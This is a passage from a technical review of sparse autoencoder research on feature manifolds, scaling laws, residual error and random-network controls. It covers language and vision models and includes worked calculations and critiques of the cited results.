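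The team trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million samples, with limits of 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 14, 16, 20 and 25 active latents. They tested the SAEs on another million samples, for which they had recorded each manifold's true contribution.

Their main score is restricted explained variance, which measures how much of a manifold's contribution a few latents can rebuild. For one manifold, the team took all samples in which it was active. They picked the decoder direction that explained the most variance in its true contributions *m*, removed that part, and repeated the step until they had *n* directions. They then kept only the values that the SAE had actually given those latents, decoded them into a reconstruction *m̂*, and computed

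$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \|m - \hat m\|^2}{\sum \|m - \bar m\|^2}$$

where *m̄* is the average contribution. They varied *n* from two below the dimension of the manifold's space to two above it.

For the circle with *n* = 2, the procedure picks two perpendicular directions. With the four capturing latents, each is active on only half of the circle, so *R*² is 0.5, although the full group reconstructs the circle perfectly. With the twelve tiling latents, each of the two chosen covers a twelfth of the circle, and *R*² is 0.16. The score therefore distinguishes the solutions, but a value well below 1 does not rule out a compact group.

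Capture was best when the SAE was limited to about four active latents. With fewer, the SAE broke each manifold into pieces and assigned them to unrelated groups of latents. With many more, redundant latents fired at every point (dilution).

Bhalla and colleagues tracked the change with two further measures. Support size is the number of latents that fire on at least 10 percent of a manifold's points. Receptive field spread is the average distance between the points where a latent fires, divided by the average distance between points on the whole manifold. In the circle example, the spread is about 0.73 for the four capturing latents, which each cover half the circle, and 0.14 for twelve latents that fire one at a time.

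The best limit of four active latents is lower than full capture would require. The eight shapes average 2.6 dimensions, so four active manifolds have about ten in total. An SAE with four active latents has only one for each active manifold, so it can't fully reproduce a position on a sphere. The peak marks where a few latents best explained a manifold's contribution, but the SAE had not recovered all the manifolds at that limit.

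The 48 manifolds need 126 dimensions in total and the data have 128, so lack of space does not explain the poor recovery at other limits. The benchmark therefore contains no superposition. Its random subspaces overlap, but a linear map could separate all 48 contributions. A network that packs in many more manifolds could be harder for an SAE.

### The pattern of joint firing

Nobody knows the true contributions in a language model, so Bhalla and colleagues looked for a signature in which latents fire together. They recorded each latent *j* as *sⱼ* = 1 when active and −1 when inactive, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists first used to describe magnets:

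$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i\, s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i\, s_j$$

The number *hᵢ* accounts for how often latent *i* fires. Given the state of all the other latents, the coupling *Jᵢⱼ* is positive if latents *i* and *j* tend to fire together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are independent. Two latents with zero coupling can still be correlated if both tend to fire with a third.

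For a group of latents that represent one manifold, Bhalla and colleagues average the signs of all the couplings. This average, the signed cohesion, runs from −1 to 1.

| Arrangement | Size of the group | Predicted couplings | Signed cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | about the dimension of the space | positive | near 1 |
| Tiling (shattering) | much larger | negative | near −1 |
| Dilution | much larger | mixed | in between |

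The prediction for capture holds only if the same latents fire at every point. Among the four latents on the circle, neighbours fire together but opposite ones never do, so four of the six pairs have positive couplings and two have negative ones. This gives a cohesion of 0.33. The twelve latents that fire in neighbouring pairs have a cohesion of −0.64, which counts as tiling or dilution depending on the threshold. With non-negative latents, mixed signs are therefore weak evidence of dilution unless the group is also large.

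The team fitted the couplings by pseudo-likelihood, which predicts each latent's state from the others, with a penalty that keeps most couplings small. They then grouped strongly coupled latents, ignoring the signs of the couplings, because both capture and tiling produce strong couplings. They checked whether a few principal components explained most of each group's activity, as they should for a low-dimensional manifold.

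On the synthetic data, the groups matched the true manifolds, and decoding each group reproduced its manifold's shape. The match was cleanest at about 8 to 16 active latents, a range that includes the ten or so dimensions that four manifolds occupy. The capture score peaked at a limit of four active latents, so different SAEs score best on the two measures, even though the true manifolds are known.

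### The comparison with Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then applied the same measures to layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, whose activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions. They trained L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on 500 million tokens of text. The SAEs had 8 or 16 latents per dimension, and most had 64, 128 or 256 latents active at a time. For the main analysis, they kept only the SAEs that explained more than 85 percent of the variance.

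They wrote or collected texts in which one concept varies, such as temperature, age, day, year, colour, place or sentence length. For example, one prompt gives a temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, and another gives the hexadecimal code of a colour. They took the activation vector at the last token of each text and measured how much of the variation in these vectors they could reconstruct as they added more latents.

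As more latents were included, the explained variance kept rising well past the number of dimensions each manifold seemed to occupy, then levelled off. No small group of latents was enough to reconstruct a whole manifold. Single latents reconstructed local patches, and adding more gradually filled in the shape. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that these SAEs are in the diluted state.

Temperature is a simple case. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post from the interpretability company where much of the team works, describes two latents that fire at opposite ends of the temperature curve. One is labeled "Cold weather and its effects", and the other has a label about extreme heat. Both labels are accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the two latents belong to one ordered scale.

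The result for years is less clear. Some latents fired once every ten years, following the last digit, while others followed the decade. These latents could be tiling a helix that turns once per decade, but a network with separate linear features for the last digit and the decade could produce the same latents.

The comparison supports the claim that SAEs spread these concepts over many latents, but it is weaker evidence that curvature is the reason. Besides the concept, the text varies in wording and in the tokens that make up each number, so the SAE may need extra latents for those differences. The synthetic SAEs also had at most 25 active latents, while most of the Llama SAEs had 64 or more, and in the benchmark, having more active latents is associated with dilution.

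Different SAEs divided the same concept differently. When the team matched latents between SAEs, the latents' decoder directions agreed only weakly, but their activity on a given manifold agreed strongly, so the SAEs had preserved similar geometry with different directions. When agreement between training runs is used as a substitute for true recovery, low agreement in directions need not mean that either SAE is wrong, because two SAEs can tile a circle equally well with directions that differ by a small rotation.

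### Finding manifolds without labels

Researchers who know which concept they want can use labeled examples to choose its latents. To find unknown manifolds, they must group latents without labels. Engels and colleagues found the circle of weekdays by grouping latents with similar decoder directions. This method can fail for a captured manifold, because its latents may have perpendicular directions, and for a tiled one, because latents on opposite sides point in opposite directions.

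Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine latents in Llama, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and the probability that one latent fires given that another does separated the three concepts best. Neither the cosine similarity between decoder directions nor the correlation between latent values separated them. Nine latents are too few to establish that the Ising model is better than the much simpler conditional probability.

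The team then ran the full Ising procedure on a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents. The procedure recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

Bhalla and colleagues present this last result as a way to generate hypotheses. They regard grouping latents after training as a workaround, because many latents respond to several concepts, which blurs the couplings. Dilution makes this worse because its mixed couplings do not form clear groups.

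### The geometry that each architecture assumes

An SAE's encoder also limits which shapes the SAE can recover. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives the shape of a latent's receptive field, the region in which it can fire, for each type of SAE. A latent can fire for only one concept if its receptive field fits that concept, and not otherwise.

In L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, a latent's receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate only concepts that such a boundary separates from the rest. In a TopK SAE, only the *k* largest latents stay active. The boundaries pass through a common point, and the receptive field is a set of wedges that spread out from it, which suits concepts that differ in angle. But using a fixed *k* means assuming that every concept needs the same number of latents.

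To test the first assumption, Hindupur and colleagues placed six round clusters of points in a plane, each standing for one concept. The clusters were spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin, at distances that alternated between 1 and 3. Each SAE had 128 latents. A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one, because the inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones.

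L1 and JumpReLU SAEs detected an outer cluster with an F1 of 1, but reached at most 0.5 for an inner one. This is because a latent that points at an inner cluster and fires on all of it also fires on its two outer neighbours, which extend further in that direction. Its recall is 1 and its precision 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. This is not the limit for a flat boundary, since tilting the boundary could exclude one neighbour and raise the F1 to 0.67.

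TopK SAEs did somewhat poorly on both kinds of cluster, yet had the lowest reconstruction error when many latents could be active. Hindupur and colleagues found that these SAEs had used two perpendicular latents as axes for the whole plane. If the plane were a single two-dimensional feature, the SAEs would have captured it successfully. The result counts as a failure here because the builders defined each cluster as a separate concept, but we can't tell from activations alone which description is right.

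In a second experiment, Hindupur and colleagues tested whether SAEs can handle concepts of different dimensions. They generated five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 and equal total variance. Each SAE had 512 latents. A TopK SAE explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when *k* exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other types of SAE activated more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters and kept the error low for nearly all of them.

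The exact threshold is uncertain because the team tested only powers of two for *k*. In a round cluster with *D* dimensions, *k* perpendicular directions explain *k*/*D* of the variance, so explaining 80 percent would take 4.8 latents for the smallest cluster and 101 for the largest. The next values tested were 8 and 128, which also exceed the clusters' full dimensions of 6 and 126. The experiment shows that one fixed *k* can't suit all five clusters, but it doesn't show that *k* must exceed the dimension.

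### An SAE built from points

Hindupur and colleagues designed another SAE, SpaDE, for clusters like these. Each latent has a prototype, a point *wᵢ* in the activation space, and its value depends on the squared distance to that point:

$$z = \mathrm{Sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\,\|a - w_i\|^2\big)$$

Sparsemax turns a list of numbers into non-negative weights that sum to one, and gives low numbers a weight of exactly zero. With λ = 1 and squared distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 from three prototypes, the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The number of active latents can vary from input to input, and the receptive fields stay close to the prototypes.

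SpaDE detected both inner and outer clusters with an F1 of 1. It also had the most specific latents for parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and for ten image classes in the vision model DINOv2. Hindupur and colleagues tested concepts that exclude one another. They warn that SpaDE can learn latents that are too specialized, and they don't propose it as the best SAE for every purpose.

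Those limits matter when an activation is a sum of several manifolds, because each prototype represents one combination of values. Covering two circles at twelve positions each takes 144 prototypes, but only 24 directions. Bhalla and colleagues prove that such prototypes can't stay close to the separate manifolds. If two manifolds lie in perpendicular spaces and the second stays at least δ from the origin, every prototype that fits their sum to within ε is at least δ − ε from the first. On Llama, SpaDE explained about 62 percent of the variance, compared with about 84 percent or more for the standard types.

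### Selecting blocks of directions

A method for sums of manifolds could select groups of directions instead of single directions. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) calls such methods block-sparse featurizers. The encoder gives each block a short vector of values, which may be negative, and keeps the blocks whose vectors have the largest norms. The norm indicates how strongly a feature is present, and the values indicate where on the feature's manifold the activation lies.

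This changes the penalty that favored tiling. An ordinary SAE uses two active latents to represent a circle exactly, but a block method uses one active block. Replacing that block with twelve local ones would not reduce the number of active blocks, and it would make the reconstruction worse. Fel and colleagues show that a penalty on the number of active blocks follows from a model in which each feature occupies a flat space of fixed dimension and is either absent or equally likely to be anywhere within a ball.

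They tested three versions on 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half the features were line segments and half were curved shapes, with four active per sample. The features need about 237 dimensions in total, so this test, unlike that of Bhalla and colleagues, includes superposition. The score was the fraction of a feature's variance that a single block could rebuild.

| Method | Average *R*² |
|---|---|
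| Least squares with the true spaces known | 0.99 |
| Block-sparse featurizers, three versions | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| SMixAE, as published | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE, with one latent per dimension of the feature | 0.53 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers, as published | 0.38 |

SMixAE also uses groups of latents, but restricts their values with a rectifier, which suppresses negative values. Allowing negative values and selecting whole blocks for each sample raised its score to 0.85. A mixture of factor analyzers assumes that each activation comes from a single subspace, so it can't represent a sum. Decoding its subspaces as a sum raised its score to 0.88. The data match the block method's assumptions exactly, so its high scores are not evidence about the form of real features.

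Fel and colleagues also trained a block-sparse featurizer on InceptionV1, an image classifier in which researchers had already found neurons that each respond to curves of a particular orientation. Those neurons, like the latents of an ordinary SAE, each cover part of the range of orientations, whereas a single 16-dimensional block covered all of it. As the curve turned through 360 degrees, 59 percent of the variation in the block followed a cycle that completes once per turn, 18 percent a cycle that completes twice, and 12 percent a cycle that completes three times. In a control that kept the once-per-turn cycle and replaced everything else with random noise, the other two cycles each accounted for only 0.04 percent.

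The control shows that the faster cycles come from the network, not from noise or the method, but it does not show that the network represents orientation as one object. A set of separate detectors, each with its own direction and preferred orientation, would also produce faster cycles, and a 16-dimensional block can hold several of them.

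## What training and scaling behaviour reveals

Researchers don't need to know a real network's true features to compare SAE training on that network with training on each theory's generator. They can measure how the loss falls as the SAE gets wider, which features it learns first, how many latents die, and how much SAEs trained from different random seeds differ. Most of the work concerns the scaling curve, which plots reconstruction loss against the number of latents, because there is a mathematical reason to expect curved features to change it.

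### Dividing latents among features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as the division of a fixed budget. The SAE has *N* latents and gives *nᵢ* of them to feature *i*, which is active on a fraction *pᵢ* of inputs. If *Lᵢ*(*n*) is the lowest loss that *n* latents can reach on feature *i*, the total loss is

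$$\mathcal{L}(N) = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

The losses add up in this way if each latent fires for only one feature, its decoder direction lies in that feature's subspace, and the subspaces are perpendicular. Absorption and overlapping directions break these conditions, and Michaud and colleagues accept that the model is a simplification. Its mathematics comes from Ari Brill's 2024 model of how neural networks divide their capacity among parts of the data.

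The first latent given to an on-off feature with a fixed direction lowers that feature's loss from 1 to λ, and further latents don't change it. The best SAE with *N* latents therefore gives one to each of the *N* most common features. If feature frequencies follow a power law, *pᵢ* ∝ *i*<sup>−(1+α)</sup>, the loss from features without a latent is the sum of *pᵢ* over all ranks beyond *N*, which is proportional to *N*<sup>−α</sup>. Linear features are thus enough to produce a power-law scaling curve.

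A manifold that the SAE can tile keeps taking latents, because narrower tiles lower the loss a little further. Suppose the loss on every feature falls as *n*<sup>−β</sup>. At the best allocation, one more latent must bring the same benefit wherever it goes, since otherwise moving a latent would lower the total:

$$\beta\, p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)} = \text{constant} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

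The SAE discovers features down to the rank *D* at which *nᵢ* falls to about 1. This makes *nᵢ* roughly (*D*/*i*)<sup>γ</sup>, so

$$N \approx D^{\gamma} \sum_{i=1}^{D} i^{-\gamma}$$

If β is larger than α, γ is below 1 and the sum grows as *D*<sup>1−γ</sup>. The number of discovered features, *D*, is then proportional to the number of latents, *N*, and the loss falls as *N*<sup>−α</sup>, as it does for on-off features.

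If β is smaller than α, γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant. In that case

$$D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} \propto N^{-\beta}$$

As the SAE gets wider, the number of features it discovers per latent falls toward zero. Michaud and colleagues call this scaling pathological because most new latents subdivide common manifolds instead of finding rarer features.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent for discovered features is 1.05/1.5 = 0.7. Making an SAE a hundred times wider therefore yields only 100<sup>0.7</sup>, or about 25, times as many features and lowers the loss by only 21 percent. The most common feature alone takes about a third of all latents. If β were above 0.5, the same increase in width would yield a hundred times as many features and lower the loss by 90 percent.

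A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. In a simulation with α = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold with a small β and all the others on-off. An SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features. The equal-benefit rule gives nearly the same number for β = 0.05. Adding a feature helps more than adding a latent to the manifold until the next feature's frequency, *i*<sup>−1.5</sup> relative to the manifold's, falls to 0.05 × *n*<sup>−1.05</sup>, the benefit of one more latent when the manifold already has *n*. For *n* near 100 million, that happens at rank 2.9 million.

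### Hollow spheres and varying strengths

The value of β depends on the manifold's shape, so Michaud and colleagues trained L1 SAEs on one artificial shape at a time. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents divided a circle into progressively narrower arcs, and the loss kept falling as the number of latents grew into the dozens. On higher-dimensional hollow spheres of radius 1, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. For spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05.

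When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for the positive and one for the negative half of each axis. JumpReLU SAEs behaved the same way. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic because real features, such as the circular features in GPT-2, vary in strength. They think it is probably the strongest argument that manifolds do not cause pathological scaling in practice.

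The way these SAEs decide when a latent fires could explain the change. Suppose a latent fires when its reading exceeds 0.9. On a circle of radius 1, it covers 26 degrees on either side of its direction. At radius 2 it covers 63 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it never fires, so a single threshold can't keep its tile narrow at every radius. A TopK SAE ranks its latents instead, and doubling the activation vector doesn't change the ranking if the encoder has no bias terms. It might therefore keep tiling a sphere of varying radius, but the experiments covered only L1 and JumpReLU SAEs.

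### Looking for the two exponents in real networks

To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 language models. They sorted latents by how often they fire and measured the slope of the curve on logarithmic axes. The slope was −0.74 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with about 32,000, which they interpreted as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is −(1 + α), so these slopes imply α values of −0.26 and −0.43.

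A negative α estimated from latents does not rule out pathological scaling, even though it is below any positive β, because a latent's frequency need not match a feature's. When many latents tile a common feature, they divide its firings among them, which flattens the latents' frequency curve. The features' own frequencies could therefore fall more steeply than the latents' do.

Tightly clustered decoder directions would be more direct evidence of tiling, since many latents on one small shape must point in almost the same direction. In SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, nearest neighbours were more similar than random directions would be, but few were nearly parallel. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the SAE that Michaud and colleagues examined, which had about 262,000 latents, every such neighbour was dead, meaning it had not fired once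 in over 250 million tokens.

Many of the surviving latents fired on single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE began to tile a manifold and training then eliminated one latent from each close pair, which would lower L0. SAEs for the image classifier InceptionV1 had many more near-parallel latents, but these may be duplicates. An L1 penalty does little to discourage duplicates, because two identical latents at half strength incur the same penalty as one at full strength.

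The lack of crowding is only weak evidence against tiling when the manifold has many dimensions. By a rough calculation, the typical cosine similarity between a random direction in seven dimensions and its nearest neighbour is 0.9 among 1,000 directions and 0.95 among 10,000. An SAE could therefore tile such a manifold with thousands of latents and still have few pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.97.

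Michaud and colleagues leave the question open because they know neither the true feature frequencies, which set α, nor the shapes of real manifolds, which set β. They are also unsure how an SAE would treat a manifold that has few intrinsic dimensions but ripples through many others.

### Scaling curves on language models and on noise

The standard measurements of SAE scaling date from 2024, when Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and on models of the GPT-4 family. The largest had 16 million latents. For GPT-4, the loss with *n* latents, *k* of them active, followed

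$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The loss is the share of variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The second term does not depend on *n*, so it sets a floor on the loss. With 32 active latents, the formula gives a floor of 0.20, and the first term falls as *n*<sup>−0.16</sup>. With 128 active latents, the floor is 0.18 and the first term falls as *n*<sup>−0.22</sup>. So a generator could match or miss the real curve because of the sparsity setting alone.

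Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor on reconstruction error, because an SAE with unlimited latents could place one in every direction and reconstruct any input with a single active latent. They suggested that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, some perhaps as unstructured as noise, and that reconstruction of the less structured components improves more slowly with width.

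Pure Gaussian noise is the extreme case. For SAEs trained on noise in 768 dimensions, the same number as in GPT-2 small, the loss scaled with the number of latents with an exponent of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 for GPT-2. Doubling the number of latents therefore lowers the loss by 3 percent on noise and by 16 percent on GPT-2.

That difference rules out pure noise as a model of GPT-2's activations, but it doesn't favour linear features over manifolds, because on-off features with α = 0.26 and tiled manifolds with β = 0.26 give the same slope in the allocation model. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026) reaches a related result for a simpler prediction problem, where sparse but informative inputs alone produce power laws for both model size and amount of data.

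A shallow slope does not show that the data are noise either. Gaussian vectors in 768 dimensions have nearly the same length, so they form a hollow sphere. Their exponent is close to the one Michaud and colleagues measured on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, although that measurement included the sparsity penalty.

The feature frequencies in a generator matter as much as its geometry. SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features, whose frequencies fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of only 0.5. Under the allocation model, the loss from missing features would be proportional to 128 − √*N*, where *N* is the number of latents. This is not a power law, and it reaches zero at 16,384 latents. If the benchmark's curve didn't match GPT-2's, researchers would therefore need to try other frequencies before treating the mismatch as evidence against linear features.

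Training choices can change the curve too. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as *n*<sup>0.6</sup> on GPT-2 small, so an SAE a hundred times wider needs about 16 times as much data. If every SAE gets the same amount, the widest are furthest from convergence, and the curve flattens as if it had reached a floor. The largest learning rate that converges fell as 1/√*n*, so one fixed rate can't suit all widths. TopK SAEs also had steeper curves than ReLU SAEs at the same L0.

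Dead latents have a similar effect. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of latents died. Gao and colleagues reduced this to 7 percent in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss for dead latents. If 90 percent of latents die, the SAE uses only a tenth of its nominal width, which multiplies the loss by 1.8 when the exponent is −0.26.

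### The error that remains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what lies beneath the floor. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, the unexplained share of variance for an SAE with *W* latents was

$$0.186 + 2.708\, W^{-0.317}$$

This gives 31 percent for 16,000 latents and 22 percent for a million. The larger SAEs mostly did badly on the same tokens as the smaller ones.

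A linear map from the activation vector to the SAE's error vector explained between 15 and 72 percent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. When Engels and colleagues added this prediction to the reconstruction at layer 20, about 12 percent of the activations' variance remained unexplained at every SAE width. In some other layers, the unexplained share shrank a little as the SAEs got wider.

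To explain the pattern, they proposed that an activation vector consists of sparse linear features plus a dense component, which could be noise or nonlinear features. An SAE's error then has three sources: features without a latent, the dense component, and mistakes the SAE introduces. Widening the SAE reduces only the error from missing features.

Engels and colleagues tested this account on artificial activations. They took the reconstructions of a trained SAE, whose features they knew exactly, and removed up to half the latents to imitate smaller SAEs. They added noise to the activations to represent the dense component, and to the reconstructions to represent the SAE's mistakes. The artificial data showed the same constant remainder, and the estimated amounts of the two kinds of noise correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the true amounts.

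A generator that summed about 100 active features per sample, out of 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, failed the same test. Even without noise, its remainder followed a parabola instead of a flat line as features went missing. Both generators satisfy the linear representation hypothesis, so whether a linear model matches Gemma depends on how its directions are arranged. The successful generator took its directions from an SAE trained on Gemma, so if that SAE had tiled curved features, those tiles would have been among the generator's directions.

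A weak encoder probably does not cause the constant remainder, because replacing it with a step-by-step search lowered the total error by 3 to 5 percent but left the remainder almost unchanged. Linear features that the SAE has not yet learned are also an unlikely cause. New SAEs trained on the remainder had latents that were harder to interpret than those of SAEs trained on the linearly predictable error, and they left more of the variance unexplained (59 percent versus 54 percent). Tiled manifolds, magnitude codes and noise remain possible causes.

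Another measurement by Engels and colleagues says more about the form of the features. Suppose that on-off features have perpendicular directions *dᵢ* of length 1 and fixed strengths *sᵢ*, and that *S* is the set of active features. A linear probe *v* = Σ *sᵢdᵢ* then gives the squared length of any activation exactly:

$$v \cdot a = \sum_{i \in S} s_i^2 = \|a\|^2$$

A linear probe cannot predict the squared length that a circle centred on the origin adds to an activation, because the circle adds the same squared length at every angle, while any linear reading of it averages to zero around the circle. A linear probe predicted the squared length of Gemma's and Llama's activations almost perfectly, which Engels and colleagues take as some support for the linear hypothesis. The result is evidence against activations that consist mostly of centred circles, but not against circles that lie away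 from the origin, because a probe can detect their constant offset whenever they are active.

### Geometry from layer to layer

Scaling studies before 2026 mostly fitted scaling laws to one layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted them to all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs. They compared the width exponents at 50 active latents with the geometry of each layer's activations.

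They estimated intrinsic dimension from each activation's distances to its two nearest neighbours. To estimate curvature, they fitted one flat space to an activation's 30 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest, then measured how much more of the variance the fit to 200 missed. Layers with more curvature gained less from extra latents. In the 9B model, curvature alone accounted for 93 percent of the variation in the exponent between layers.

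Geometry changes steadily with depth, so anything else that changes with depth could have produced this match. Zaher and colleagues therefore left out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their exponents from the rest. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together predicted them with an *R*² of 0.83 in the 2B model and 0.96 in the 9B model. No formula based on depth alone did better than 0.18, although some had fitted the full set of layers almost perfectly.

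To separate the effects of dimension and curvature, they built 150 artificial manifolds by bending flat patches of 4 to 16 dimensions inside a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents and widths of 256 to 4,096 latents. Among the 113 curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions, dimension accounted for 82 percent of the variation in how fast reconstruction error fell with width, and curvature for 9 percent. Across the same manifolds, curvature accounted for 51 percent of the variation in error at the greatest width, and dimension for 23 percent. The SAEs reconstructed the unbent patches almost perfectly.

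In Gemma, curvature may therefore predict the slope mainly because it raises the floor. Most layers have SAEs of only two comparable widths, too few to separate the slope from the floor. Three layers of the 2B model have SAEs of more widths, and there, adding a floor to the fit raised the exponents from 0.12–0.23 to 0.38–0.40.

Zaher and colleagues also argue that, at fixed sparsity, curvature leaves an error that adding latents cannot remove. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues, who observe that an SAE with unlimited latents could have one for every direction. In their conclusion, Zaher and colleagues make the safer claim that the error falls only slowly over the widths that researchers can train. Even that claim depends on how the SAEs were trained, because the wider Gemma Scope SAEs did not receive enough extra data to converge as well as the narrower ones. In the first two layers of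 the 9B model, the wider SAE had the higher loss.

A layer's activations can also measure as curved even when none of its features are curved. In a sparse linear code, an activation's nearest neighbours tend to share its active features, but a larger neighbourhood includes inputs with different active features. The larger neighbourhood therefore spans more dimensions, which the estimator measures as curvature. The artificial data did not include this case, because each unbent patch was a single flat space without features that switch on and off. Running the same estimators on samples from SynthSAEBench would show how much curvature they measure in a purely linear code.

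### Learning order, dead latents and seeds

The remaining kinds of behaviour have received less attention in comparisons between theories.

| Behaviour | On-off linear features | Tiled manifolds | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SAE learns common features first | yes | yes | any loss averaged over inputs |
| A common feature gains latents as the SAE widens | no | yes | feature splitting in a hierarchy |
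| Many latents die | if latents outnumber features | if near-copies die | learning rate, initialization, no auxiliary loss |
| Seeds disagree on directions | only if training fails | yes, slightly | too few latents, poor sparsity setting |

A team at Anthropic found in 2024 that SAEs learn concepts roughly in order of how often they occur. A hierarchical code would also produce this order, because a parent concept occurs at least as often as its child, so the order doesn't favour any of the theories. Too little training can hide the order. In the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, latents for known properties began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens.

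Counting the latents for one known feature at several widths would be more informative. An on-off feature should keep a single latent, whereas the number of latents for a common manifold grows in proportion to *N* when β is below α. A researcher could do this for the days of the week without knowing any other feature. Splitting would also raise the count, but only until each day had its own latent.

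A finely tiled circle can look as stable across seeds as a set of linear features, so agreement between seeds may not distinguish them. Each training run can place the circle's latents at a different rotation. If four evenly spaced latents capture the circle, the best-matching latents from two runs have an average cosine of 0.90. With twelve, the average is 0.99, because each latent has a closer match in the other run.

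## Controls against structure that is not there

Several interpretability tests give much the same result when the network has learned nothing or the SAE's directions are random. Controls can expose such results, but each control removes only one source of structure, so the choice of control determines what a test can show.

### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In one version, they redrew every weight from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and redrew the rest. A third was the model before its first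 training step. They also fed the trained model random noise in place of the embeddings, so that a token never had the same vector twice.

The team scored 100 latents from each SAE by automated interpretability. A language model described each latent, then used the description to predict whether highlighted tokens in other texts activated it. Trained and random networks had similar scores, especially among the larger models, while the noise input gave scores near chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and random networks.

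A random network probably produces latents that are easy to describe because it still receives real text. Each token has its own vector, and random layers scramble these vectors without merging them. An SAE can therefore find a latent for "Tuesday" in a network that cannot use the word. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already a sparse mixture of many properties, which random layers preserve or amplify, but they do not establish the mechanism.

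Heap and colleagues did separate trained from random networks with one measure, the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens. This entropy is 0 bits for a latent that fires on a single token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. It rose from layer to layer in trained networks, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in random networks. The noise input also gave consistently high entropy, so high entropy indicates abstraction only if the latent also has an accurate description.

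The choice of randomization method also matters. On several measures, the networks with redrawn weights were closer to the trained network than the untrained original was, possibly because redrawing preserves the overall size of the weights. A researcher who used only the untrained original as a control would overestimate the effect of training.

### Board games

Random networks do much worse when researchers check latents against facts that a network has to compute. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used transformers trained on lists of chess or Othello moves. The models are never given the board position, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8 percent of the time, which requires keeping track of the pieces. For chess, the team tested 768 properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each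 of the 64 squares.

Their first score, coverage, finds the latent *i* and firing threshold *t* that best detect each property *g* in the set *G*, and averages the resulting F1 scores:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t}\, F_1(i, t;\, g)$$

The second score, board reconstruction, uses only latents that detected a property with a precision of at least 0.95 in 1,000 games. If any of these latents fires in a new game, the procedure predicts that the property holds. The score is the F1 of the predicted board.

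| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random network shows how much coverage an SAE can get without any learned knowledge of the board. Its coverage is above zero partly because the score uses the best of thousands of latents for each property. Coverage also depends on how common the properties are. A latent that fired on every position would have an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*) for a property that holds in a fraction *p* of positions. On average, *p* is at most 4 percent in chess but about 25 percent on a half-full Othello board, which may explain the higher coverage in Othello.

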